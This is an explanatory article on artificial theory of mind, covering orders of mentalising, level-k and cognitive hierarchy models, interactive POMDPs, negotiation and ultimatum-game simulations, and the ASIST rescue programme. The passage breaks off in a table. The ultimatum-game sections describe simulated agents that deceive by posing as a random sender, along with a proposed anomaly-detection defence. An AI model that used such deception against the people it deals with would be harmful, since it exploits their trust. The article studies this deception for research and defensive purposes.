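# Artificial theory of mind: how AI agents could match the depth of their reasoning about others to the other agent and the situation

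## What does it mean to reason about another mind at a certain depth?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and so to explain and predict what they do. Using this ability is called mentalising. The term "theory of mind" dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one. Developmental psychologists, economists and computer scientists have since adopted the concept. Artificial theory of mind is the attempt to build the ability into software agents, including those that run on large language models.

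The best-known test of theory of mind involves a false belief. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the ball to a box. The tester then asks a child where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true, while one who answers "in the box" has only reported where the ball is. Variations on this story, which goes back to experiments of the 1980s, dominate the theory of mind tests that researchers now give to language models, according to *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024).

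Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. *Feeling, caring, knowing*, a study of boys with psychopathic tendencies or autism, used a story about a boy and a girl who have some chocolate to share. When the girl is out of sight, the boy hides the chocolate in his bag. Asking where she thinks it is would be the same test as Sally's. But the girl watched him through the window, and he doesn't know it. To work out where the boy thinks she will look, the listener has to represent what he believes about what she believes, and ignore both where the chocolate is and what she actually knows. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* reports that children start to pass spoken tests of the simpler kind at about four, and need another one to three years for the nested kind.

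### Orders of mentalising

The order of an agent's mentalising is the number of nested minds it represents. Suppose two drivers, Dana and Omar, meet on a road so narrow that one of them has to pull onto the verge. (The case is adapted from Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*.)

At order 0, Dana has no model of Omar's mind. She treats his car as part of the road conditions and keeps to the middle, where the surface is best. At order 1, she models Omar as an order-0 driver who wants to get through and will hold the middle, so she pulls over. At order 2, she models him as an order-1 driver who expects her to hold the middle and will pull over, so she drives on. At order 3, she models him as an order-2 driver. He thinks she expects him to hold the middle, and he is counting on her to pull over, so she does.

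An agent of order k predicts what an agent of order k−1 would do in the other's place, then picks its best response. A higher order does not by itself produce a better result. If Dana and Omar both reason at order 2, each expects the other to pull over, and they meet head-on. If both reason at order 1, they both pull over. Dana also does the same thing at order 1 as at order 3, so nobody could tell her order from a single manoeuvre.

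Papers start counting orders at different points, which causes much confusion. Mu and colleagues use the numbering just defined. So do *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), which simulates the evolution of mentalising, and *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), an economics paper that counts "steps of thinking". *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) starts at one, so its "first-order" player ignores the other player's goals.

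The computer scientist Nitay Alon and colleagues measure "depth of mentalising" (DoM) on a scale that starts at −1. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) explains the scale with a friend who fails to wave back at you in the street. A friend who has not seen you is acting without any regard to you, at DoM(−1). If you conclude that she did not see you, you are reasoning at DoM(0). If you conclude that she saw you and chose to ignore you, you are at DoM(1), because your explanation now gives her a model of you. DoM(k) is therefore order k+1. The same shift applies to the label ToM(k) in an earlier paper on buyers and sellers, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023).

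| Source | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k model (explained below) | level 0 | level 1 | level 2 | level 3 |
| Camerer and colleagues | step 0 | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 |
| Devaine and colleagues | 0-ToM | 1-ToM | 2-ToM | 3-ToM |
| Mu and colleagues | ToM-0 | ToM-1 | ToM-2 | ToM-3 |
| Alon and colleagues, paranoia paper | DoM(−1) | DoM(0) | DoM(1) | DoM(2) |
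| Alon and colleagues, buyer and seller paper | ToM(−1) | ToM(0) | ToM(1) | ToM(2) |
| Yoshida and colleagues | first-order | second-order | third-order | fourth-order |

Two agents of the same order do not necessarily reason alike, because the papers define order 0 differently. In Camerer and colleagues' model, the order-0 player picks at random. In Devaine and colleagues' model, it tracks how often its opponent has made each choice and acts on the assumption that the pattern will continue. In the paranoia paper's bargaining game, one kind of order-0 agent offers less after each acceptance and more after each refusal. None of these agents has a model of the other's mind, though the last two respond to what the other does. Because every higher order builds on an assumption about order 0, two order-2 agents can make quite different predictions about the same opponent.

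### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists have studied depth of reasoning mostly through a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Game theory predicts that everyone will guess zero. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody should guess more than 67. If everybody sees that, nobody should guess more than about 44, and repeating this reasoning leaves only zero. In practice, the average guess is typically between 20 and 35, according to Camerer and colleagues, and approaches zero only when the same group plays repeatedly.

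The level-k model accounts for the gap by letting the reasoning stop early. Each player assumes that all the others reason exactly one level below. Level-0 players guess anything, with an average of 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and answers 22.2, and a level-3 player answers 14.8. (In a large group a player can ignore the effect of her own guess on the average.)

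It is odd to suppose that everyone else in a room reasons to precisely the same depth. In a cognitive hierarchy, the alternative that Camerer and colleagues propose, each player assumes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The spread follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, τ, the average number of steps. The share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

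A player at level k knows the true relative proportions of players at lower levels and rescales them to add up to one, leaving out anyone who reasons at her level or above. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players, so a level-2 player puts a weight of 0.4 on level 0 and 0.6 on level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7.

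| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in a cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Share of players, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |

The two models diverge as players reason through more steps. Level-k guesses keep falling toward zero, regardless of who is playing. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a population with the shares in the table guesses about 33.5 on average, so the winning number is 22.3. Each further step moves a player's guess closer to that number by a smaller amount. Deep thinkers in this model have nearly correct beliefs about the population, whereas in the level-k model their beliefs get worse with every step. But Camerer and colleagues report that the level-k assumption fits the experimental data about as well as their own, so we can't tell from people's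 choices how they picture players who think less.

The estimated average depth, τ, is modest. Across 24 samples of people playing guessing games of this type, the estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Across 60 games of other kinds, the median is 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 0.98 to 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable assumption for a game nobody has tried yet.

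Groups differ widely around that average. In guessing games, the estimated depth is 1.0 for a sample of chief executives, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Some of the samples are small (the 90 per cent interval for the 20 chief executives runs from 0.3 to 1.8), so the ranking is less reliable than the spread. Depth also varies with the situation. Raising the stakes from one dollar to four roughly doubled the estimate in one version of the game. The estimate was 0.73 in a market-entry game, compared with 1.73 in one set of games played on payoff tables.

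None of these numbers measures thought directly. For the guessing games, Camerer and colleagues chose the τ that best reproduced the average guess, and a guess of 33 can come from one careful step of reasoning or from a hunch. Still, the estimates are evidence that an agent that expects people to reason all the way to equilibrium will often be wrong about them, and that no single depth describes everyone.

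### Beliefs that change during an interaction

A guessing game can be over in one move. Most interactions go on for longer, and an agent learns about the other as they unfold. The usual starting point for modelling this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes a single agent acting in a world whose state it cannot fully see. The agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revises it after each action and observation:

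b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief that the world was in state s, and b′(s′) is the new belief that it is now in state s′. T is the probability that action a turns s into s′, and summing over all the old states gives a forecast of the new one. The agent then multiplies the forecast for each s′ by O, the probability of the observation o if s′ is the true state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

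*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) illustrates this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns the agent 10, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. At first it considers the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. One growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 on average. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door would then gain about 6.7 on average.

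In a two-agent version of the problem, the second agent can also listen or open doors, and the tiger may change places whenever a door opens. A plain POMDP, which corresponds to order 0 in the formalism, can treat the second agent only as noise, with a fixed chance each turn that something disturbs the tiger. Growls become less informative because the tiger may have moved between them. The first agent can also never learn anything about the second, however long they play, because the noise is constant.

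The interactive POMDP, or IPOMDP, of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi adds the other agent's type to the hidden state. A type is a complete hypothesis about the other agent, including its preferences, abilities and current beliefs. The agent is now uncertain about both where the tiger is and what type of agent it is dealing with. For example, one possible state is that the tiger is on the left and the other agent, which has the same payoffs, is 85 per cent sure of that. The agent cannot see or directly change the other's type. It has to infer the type from what happens, and can influence the other's beliefs only through what the other observes.

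The agent updates its beliefs as before, but with two more steps. To forecast the state of the world, it must first predict what the other agent did, which it derives from each candidate type. It must also work out what the other agent has probably observed and how those observations changed that agent's beliefs. Suppose both agents have listened once and ours has heard a growl from the left. Our agent is 85 per cent sure of the tiger's position, and the other agent's hearing is equally imperfect, so the chance that the other also heard the growl from the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.75. After only one growl, the other agent will probably listen again, so ours can plan on the tiger staying where it is for another turn.

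If the other agent is itself an IPOMDP agent, then its type contains beliefs about our agent's type, which contain beliefs about the other's, without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut this regress off at a finite level. Their level 0 is the plain POMDP, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on, so their levels coincide with orders. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) starts from the resulting limitation that an agent has no correct hypothesis for an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. Adding levels also takes much more computation. With M candidate models at each level, an agent of level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

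Both the level-k model and the IPOMDP fix an agent's order before play begins, so an order-3 driver would go through the same nested reasoning for Omar, for a learner frozen at the wheel and for a parked van. People seem to be more flexible, judging by how much Camerer and colleagues' estimates vary with the stakes and the game. Adaptive mentalising means changing one's order to suit the other agent and the situation. Alon's 2026 research statement, *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, makes it a central aim for artificial agents. How could an agent adapt its order in this way without wasting effort on levels it does not need?

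## What does deeper reasoning gain, and when does it do harm?

Whether an agent needs another level of reasoning depends on how much that level improves its results. Simulations are a good way to measure this because the experimenter sets each agent's level directly, while researchers who study people have to infer it from the choices people make.

### Hiding a preference from a seller

The 2023 model by Alon and colleagues follows a buyer and a seller through three stages. First, the buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, earning the value she places on the fruit minus the distance to it. The seller, who knows the distances but not her tastes, watches her choice and then sets a price for each fruit. Finally, she buys one of the two. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices, so a buyer who values the apple at 7 values the orange at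 3.

An order-0 buyer (ToM(−1) in the paper's notation) treats the walk and the purchase as separate decisions. She tends to go to an apple if she values it at more than the number of steps to reach it. An order-1 seller (ToM(0)) can therefore infer her preferences from her choice. If she walks 8 steps for an apple, she probably values it at 8 or more, so he charges just under 8.

An order-2 buyer (ToM(1)) anticipates this and will take a small loss to mislead him. Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and she values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. (These sums leave out the random noise in the simulated choices.) If she walks to the orange, she gains 1. The seller then prices oranges at about 8, so she gains another 1 by buying one, for a total of 2. If she walks to the apple, she loses 1, but the seller learns only that she values apples at 2 or more. His best prices are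 then 5.5 for the apple and 4.5 for the orange. She buys the orange and gains 4.5, for a total of 3.5.

In the simulation, the order-2 buyer takes an apple that is within two steps whatever her tastes. She also understates how much she likes distant fruit. When the apple is 7 steps away, an order-0 buyer will usually take it if she values it above 7, while an order-2 buyer usually only does so above about 7.5.

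An order-3 seller (ToM(2)) has a model of these tricks, so he gives less weight to the buyer's choice. He learns nothing from a buyer who takes a very near apple, because every order-2 buyer would do the same. As the apple gets farther away, a buyer has to go farther to bluff, and the seller raises his price, but by less than the extra distance. Once the apple is farther away than the orange, choosing it is very strong evidence of the buyer's preference, because a bluffer would have gone to the orange.

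Alon and colleagues measure both sides of this contest with information theory. The mutual information between the buyer's tastes and her first choice is the amount by which the choice reduces uncertainty about the tastes, on average. It is zero if she makes the same choice whatever she wants. The order-2 buyer lowers it well below the order-0 buyer's figure, especially when one fruit is close. For the seller, the measure is how far his belief moves:

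D = Σ_r p(r | a) · log [ p(r | a) / p(r) ]

Here p(r) is his belief about her tastes before he sees her choice a, and p(r | a) is his belief afterwards. D is zero if he ignores the choice. When the buyer takes the nearer fruit, D is lower for the order-3 seller than for the order-1 seller, and falls to zero at the shortest distances.

An order-4 buyer (ToM(3)) therefore has little to gain. If she dropped the bluff and walked to the fruit she prefers, the suspicious seller would overcharge her for it. So she mostly behaves like an order-2 buyer, with a few small ruses when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of depth level off, at least in settings like theirs. The buyer can signal only once in this game, so a longer game might give her more options.

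### Where the advantage runs out in competition

The same levelling off appears in quite different games. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, matched agents of orders 0 to 4 in four games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In each game, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average, so an agent can profit only by finding a pattern in its opponent's choices.

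Suppose both players in a game of rock-paper-scissors have mostly played paper so far. An order-0 player expects more paper and plays scissors. An order-1 player works out that an order-0 opponent would play scissors, so he plays rock. An order-2 player expects rock and plays paper. An order-3 player expects paper and plays scissors, the same move as the order-0 player.

These agents do not commit to their highest order. Each one makes a prediction at every order available to it and keeps a confidence c between 0 and 1 in each order above zero. After every round it updates the confidence:

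- if the prediction was right, c becomes λ + (1 − λ) · c
- if the prediction was wrong, c becomes (1 − λ) · c

The learning speed λ sets how much weight the agent gives to the latest round. The agent becomes more confident in a higher order of mentalising only if that order made a correct prediction that no lower order also made. This keeps the agent from assuming that its opponent reasons more deeply than the evidence requires. An order-2 agent that repeatedly faces order-0 behaviour will eventually play like an order-1 agent.

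Because three actions allow only three different predictions, de Weerd and colleagues added a version with five actions, each beaten by exactly one other. In a third version, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, two different replies beat each action, which makes opponents harder to predict. The fourth game, limited bidding, requires planning. Each player has five tokens, worth 1 to 5, and bids a different one in each of five rounds. The higher bid wins the round.

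| Game | Order 1 against 0 | Order 2 against 1 | Order 3 against 2 | Order 4 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | clear advantage | clear advantage, slightly smaller | small advantage | none; the faster learner wins |
| Five actions, one winning reply | clear advantage | clear advantage | small advantage | none; the faster learner wins |
| Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock | advantage in most cases | reliable only for fast learners | good against slow learners, poor against fast ones | very small |
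| Limited bidding | clear advantage | clear advantage, smaller by 0.13 | marginal | none |

Scores run from −1 to 1. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an order-1 agent beats an order-0 opponent on average whenever its learning speed is above 0.1, and it wins nearly every round if both learn fast. An order-3 agent averages above 0.5 only against an order-2 opponent that does not learn. In limited bidding, it averages above 0.1 only against such an opponent.

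The five-action game matters most for interpreting these results. Order 3 still did badly with two more actions available, so running out of distinct moves does not seem to be the only reason. Extra depth is also of little use when the other player is equally likely to do either of two things. In the lizard-Spock game, an order-2 agent that learns slowly can lose to an order-1 opponent, and de Weerd and colleagues attribute the weaker results in this game to the opponent being harder to predict.

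### Negotiating with an unknown partner

Bargaining is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) studies it with Colored Trails, a board game used as a test bed for negotiation. Two players each get four coloured chips and start at the centre of a board of 25 coloured tiles. To step onto a tile, a player has to hand in a chip of the same colour. Each player has a private goal at least three steps away, and the two take turns proposing trades until they agree or one of them withdraws.

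A player scores 100 points for each step toward the goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. A player who takes two of the three steps to her goal and has two useless chips left scores 300. If she can swap one of them for the colour she is missing, she reaches the goal and scores 850. The swap may help her partner just as much, but neither knows at first what the other needs.

Order-1 reasoning has only a limited effect in this game, while order-2 reasoning helps greatly. According to de Weerd and colleagues, an order-2 agent can reason about how its offers will communicate its interests. The buyer with the orange used the same ability to conceal her interests. People who played against the software spontaneously reasoned at order 2 when their trading partner could do so too.

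Other negotiation results vary with the setting. In an earlier Colored Trails study, *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), order 1 led to better trades and order 2 did better still by allowing for competing offers from other agents, with diminishing returns above order 2. Theory of mind helped only marginally in a much simpler open-ended bargaining game studied by Pynadath and colleagues. De Weerd and colleagues suspect that in long negotiations an agent sees so much of its partner's behaviour that it has less need to reason about the partner's mind. Predictability also matters, according to *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022).

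### Which orders would evolution favour?

If deeper reasoning about others is an advantage, why do people have so little capacity for it? The usual explanation is that it requires a large brain that uses a lot of energy. Simulations by Devaine and colleagues suggest another explanation, which depends on how much of social life is cooperative.

They let agents of orders 0 to 4 play two games repeatedly against each other. In hide and seek, one player wins if the two choose the same place, and the other wins if they choose different ones. In the battle of the sexes, both players do best by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Every pairing played 500 simulated matches, and the averages after 512 rounds went into a standard model of natural selection:

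dx_k/dt = x_k · (f_k − f̄)

Here x_k is the share of order-k agents in the population, f_k is the average payoff they earn against that population, and f̄ is the average payoff of all agents. An order's share grows when its agents earn more than the average.

In hide and seek, an agent of any order beat all those below it, and the lowest orders died out first until only order 4 was left. But the margin of victory shrank as the gap between the players' orders widened. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost. A deep agent has to learn both how its opponent reasons and how sophisticated that opponent is, and its predictions become less accurate as its own order rises.

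Cooperation produced a different mix of agents. Two agents of order 0, or two of order 1, failed to coordinate, while agents of different orders did well together. Order-1 agents with a deeper-reasoning partner did best, plausibly because the partner could foresee their choice and adapt to it. Reasoning beyond order 2 brought no further benefit. Order-0 agents died out quickly, and de Weerd and colleagues report that the population settled at two-thirds order 2 and one-third order 1.

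When the agents played a mixture of both games, the deepest order dominated until the share of cooperative encounters passed a threshold. Above it, shallower agents made up most of the population, and when games had enough rounds to learn in, orders 1 and 2 took over in most cases. The threshold was lower in longer games. Devaine and colleagues also added two kinds of agent with no theory of mind. Those that played the game-theoretic equilibrium never survived, and simple reward learners persisted only when games were very short.

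The model therefore explains limited depth without assuming that deeper reasoning demands more of the brain. The argument is stylised, though. Order 4 won the competitive contest, but it was the deepest order tested, and order 5 might have won had it been included. Greater depth also did not make the agents more generous. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, they choose the selfish option at every order, so something other than depth of reasoning must explain why people behave altruistically there.

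Order 4's victory also fits poorly with the competitive games of de Weerd and colleagues, where order 4 gained almost nothing over order 3. Selection magnifies small advantages, which could explain part of the difference. Devaine and colleagues' agents also had 512 rounds to learn about each other, while de Weerd and colleagues' agents had 20 or 50 games in a row, although extending those trials to 100 games produced much the same pattern. The two groups' agents also learn by different rules. In both sets of results, deeper reasoning gains less than one might expect from its ability to predict a simpler opponent.

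### The price of each level

The costs go the other way. Even with only five candidate models at each level, the number of planning problems that an IPOMDP agent has to solve climbs quickly:

| Levels (k) | Planning problems (5^k) | Added by the last level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 |
| 4 | 625 | 500 |

Each of these problems alone is PSPACE-hard, even with a fixed number of moves to plan for. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input. Alon and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot in practice compute the best policy at high orders both accurately and in time, and they note that earlier theoretical work mostly stopped at order 3. Their later simulations use an approximate planner for the deeper agents.

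In most of the competitive games above, the third level of reasoning gained a small fraction of what the first did. If an agent planned this way with five models, the third level would add 20 times as many planning problems as the first level needed in total.

### A sender who poses as random

In the examples so far, an unnecessary level of reasoning wasted effort but did not worsen the outcome. It can also make an agent lose money, as Alon and colleagues show using the iterated ultimatum game in their 2024 paper on paranoia.

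The game lasts 12 rounds. In each, one player, the sender, receives one unit of money and offers part of it to the other, the receiver. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Each player also has a threshold, which is the smallest amount worth having. For an offer a, an accepted round is worth

- 1 − a − η_S to the sender
- a − η_R to the receiver

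where η_S and η_R are the two thresholds. The sender's is 0.1 or 0.5 and the receiver's is 0 or 0.35.

Order 0 (DoM(−1) in the paper) has two kinds of sender. A random sender picks any offer with equal probability and ignores the reply. A threshold sender starts by offering nothing, raises its offer after a refusal and goes no higher after an acceptance. It never lets its own share fall below its threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it never offers more than 0.5.

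An order-1 receiver (DoM(0)) has to work out whether she is facing the random sender or one of the two threshold senders, and she starts out thinking that all three are equally likely. Suppose that offers come in steps of a tenth, so that a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with a probability of 1/11. A threshold sender is almost certain to offer zero first. If the first offer is zero, the probability that the sender is random therefore falls to (1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 1 + 1), or about 4 per cent. If the first offer is 0.3, she can be nearly sure that the sender is random.

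The receiver's best strategy depends on whether she faces a threshold sender or a random one. Against a threshold sender, she should keep refusing, because each refusal raises the next offer. In the simulations this takes about six rounds, after which a receiver with a threshold of zero settles for 0.5. Against a random sender, refusing achieves nothing, so she should accept any offer above her threshold.

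An order-2 sender (DoM(1)) exploits that second rule. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which is too generous for a threshold sender, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. It then drops to the lowest offer she will accept and stays there. The repeated low offers don't change her conclusion, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of t offers, with a probability of (1/11)^t. A long run of identical offers is therefore as likely from a random sender as any particular varied sequence, and both are very unlikely from a threshold sender. Her reasoning is correct given the types she knows about, but the sender's actual type is not among them.

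In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the deceptive sender keeps on average 40 per cent more than the receiver expects if its threshold is 0.1, and 70 per cent more if its threshold is 0.5, without making her change her behaviour. The deception works only if the receiver's set of hypotheses includes a type to whom she responds more favourably than to the deceiver's own. Here, that type is a random sender. The paper's main proposal is a defence that flags behaviour too regular for the type it imitates.

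An order-3 receiver (DoM(2)) can recognize the sender's pretence and respond with her own. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, a receiver with a threshold of zero refuses low offers to look like one with a threshold of 0.35, and the sender with the higher threshold improves its offers. The sender still comes out ahead because it never has to offer more than 0.4, but its lead is smaller than before, so the receiver benefits from third-order reasoning in this pairing.

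### When the deeper receiver does worse

The same order-3 receiver runs into trouble when she meets one of the simple senders. She is almost bound to over-mentalise, which means attributing more nested reasoning to another agent than it actually uses, because she believes that any sender who is not random is reasoning at order 2. Her hypotheses about whom she is playing don't include threshold senders, although her model does include them at a deeper level, as something an order-1 receiver might believe in.

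A receiver who reasons more deeply is slow to accept that a random sender really is random, because a scheming sender would also make offers that look random. She takes five rounds on average to reach the right conclusion, while an order-1 receiver takes two.

The order-3 receiver loses more reward by misjudging a threshold sender. The sender opens by offering nothing or almost nothing. An order-2 sender posing as random would not do that, so the only explanation she has left is that the sender is random. She therefore accepts most of its offers, and because it would raise its offer only after a refusal, it keeps offering the same small amount. An order-1 receiver who refused for six rounds and then accepted 0.5 in each of the other six would finish with about 3 units. The order-3 receiver could in principle have planned the same strategy, but she ends with a low reward.

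She also never discovers her error, because she believes that refusing is pointless and so never tries it. One or two refusals would bring a better offer and show her that the sender responds to her.

Much of the harm comes from the model's strict assumption that an order-3 agent must treat every strategic opponent as order 2, which leaves the agent unable to reason at a lower order when the other player does. De Weerd and colleagues' agents keep the predictions of every lower order and act on whichever has been succeeding, and Devaine and colleagues' deeper agents learn which of the lower orders they are facing. Alon and colleagues propose two similar remedies. The receiver could spread her beliefs over all lower orders, as in a cognitive hierarchy, though this takes more computation, or she could reduce her own order once she has learned that her partner isn't trying to deceive her.

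### What connects this to paranoia?

Alon and colleagues offer over-mentalising as a possible mechanism behind paranoia. They start from clinical findings that people with persecutory delusions tend to explain bad events by the malicious intentions of others, and that excessive mentalising is linked to borderline personality disorder. Their simulations suggest that a person might apply too much strategic reasoning to innocent behaviour, whereas such findings are often taken as signs of a deficit in theory of mind. The receiver in the model updates her beliefs correctly and wants only to maximise her reward, yet she ends up with a false belief that she cannot correct.

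Further simulations tested whether unpredictability alone would have the same effect. Agents in the model choose an action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a) / T), where Q(a) is the action's expected long-run value and the "temperature" T sets how noisy the choice is. At the usual temperature of 0.01, a sender prefers an option worth 0.1 more by about 22,000 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the odds are only 1.1 to 1, and the order-3 receiver mistakes a random sender for an order-2 sender with a low threshold who is playing erratically. Alon and colleagues describe this interpretation as benign and conclude that noise leads to suspicion only if the receiver takes it to be intentional.

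The link to paranoia rests on simulations in which every player was a program, and on their resemblance to what clinicians describe. That resemblance is weakest against the threshold sender, where the loss is greatest. The receiver gives in after concluding that this sender is random, which is closer to helplessness than to a belief in a plot. She shows suspicion of a plot mainly when the sender really is random, which takes her three extra rounds to recognise. The stubborn false beliefs seen in paranoia could also have other causes, such as expectations about people that are slow to change.

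Alon and colleagues describe an experiment that could separate these possibilities. People would play at least 12 rounds against each of several computerised senders of different orders, and the researchers would estimate each participant's order from their replies. If over-mentalising is involved, people with high levels of paranoia should reason too deeply about the simple senders and be slow to stop. They should do as well as others against the order-2 sender, which really is trying to deceive them.

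## When is it worth modelling another mind at all?

The agents in these simulations all have an opponent or partner whose mind matters, so none of them has to decide whether to model it. Agents that work alongside people face that decision because a person's next move may be obvious, or the agent may have a plan that works whatever the person thinks.

This question came up in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* (ASIST), a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. ASIST was set up to build software that could infer the goals and knowledge of human teammates, predict what they would need and offer help. Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* that the programme involved 320 people from 31 organisations.

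The test was a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Three players had 15 minutes to search a damaged building for victims. A medic could treat an ordinary victim alone for 10 points, but all three players had to gather to wake a critical victim, worth 50. The designers wanted players to need theory of mind, so they gave each player a map with different parts missing. They also gave them conflicting keys to the numbered markers that players could leave for each other. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here", and for the third the meanings were reversed. To predict whether that player would enter a marked room, an observer had to work out what she thought the marker meant, much as a child has to work out where Sally thinks the ball is.

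Six research teams built agents to make such predictions, and Freeman and colleagues compared them with human observers on 24 missions. All six agents beat guessing, but the human observers did better on every measure. The agents lagged furthest behind when they had to infer a player's false belief or predict what the player would do because of it.

In a later round of experiments, the agents advised the players by text. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams with no adviser. The 13 teams advised by Pynadath and colleagues' own agent had the lowest mission scores but did best on a measure of collective effort. Those teams had generally done worse on earlier tests of gaming skill. Their agent also gave the least advice of any adviser and had no explicit model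 of the rescue task.

Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages from all six agents by content. Teams scored higher when more of the messages they received shared information about, for example, victims and routes (a correlation of 0.32) or reported on the state of the mission (0.25). An agent can send some of these messages, such as an announcement that three minutes are left, without modelling anyone's mind. Teams scored lower when more of the messages were motivational (−0.24). During one mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times. Struggling teams may have attracted more encouragement, so the correlations don't prove that encouragement did harm.

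In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) concludes that players could do well at these tasks without rich social interaction, so the agents' theory of mind had little opportunity to help. Gurney worked on one of the agents, but the evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Freeman and colleagues had divided up the maps and marker keys to make players reason about each other. The agents' weakness on false beliefs could also explain why their advice achieved little. The human advisers' result fits Gurney's account better, since people are good at mentalising and their advice made no significant difference either. Still, the result would be the same if the players already understood each other well, or if they found any messages distracting.

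### A rule for when to engage

Gurney argues that researchers have concentrated on how an agent should mentalise and neglected when. The 2026 model addresses that gap for a single conflict between two agents. It is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops, and it starts from four inputs:

- complexity, from 0 to 1, which reflects the number of agents, the stakes and the history of the conflict
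- information asymmetry (IA), from 0 to 1, which is the degree to which the agents know different things
- objective tractability, which is 1 if the conflict has an analytical solution, such as a game-theoretic equilibrium, and 0 if it does not
- sophistication (S), from 0 to 1, which combines the agent's capacity for nested reasoning, its skill at modelling opponents and its ability to recognise what kind of game it is in

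The agent then makes some estimates of its own. Accessible tractability (AT) is how far it can actually work out a solution. This rises with its sophistication and its belief that a solution exists, and falls with complexity. The agent also estimates the other's sophistication (PS), starting from the assumption that the other is like itself and adjusting as signals come in. It starts to mentalise if

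λ₁ · IA + λ₂ · (1 − AT) + λ₃ · |S/PS − 1| > θ

where the λs are weights and θ is a threshold. The first term is there because an agent has nothing to gain from modelling a mind that contains only what it already knows. The second reflects the fact that an agent that can calculate its best move has less need to guess at the other's thoughts. The third grows as the agent's own sophistication and its estimate of the other's move apart.

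Suppose all the weights are 1. With an asymmetry of 0.8, accessible tractability of 0.3, own sophistication of 0.8 and perceived sophistication of 0.4, the sum is 0.8 + 0.7 + 1 = 2.5. The table compares this with other cases.

| Case | IA | 1 − AT | S | PS | Mismatch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other seems half as sophisticated | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The other seems twice as sophisticated | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
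| The other seems almost mindless | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 15 | 16.5 |
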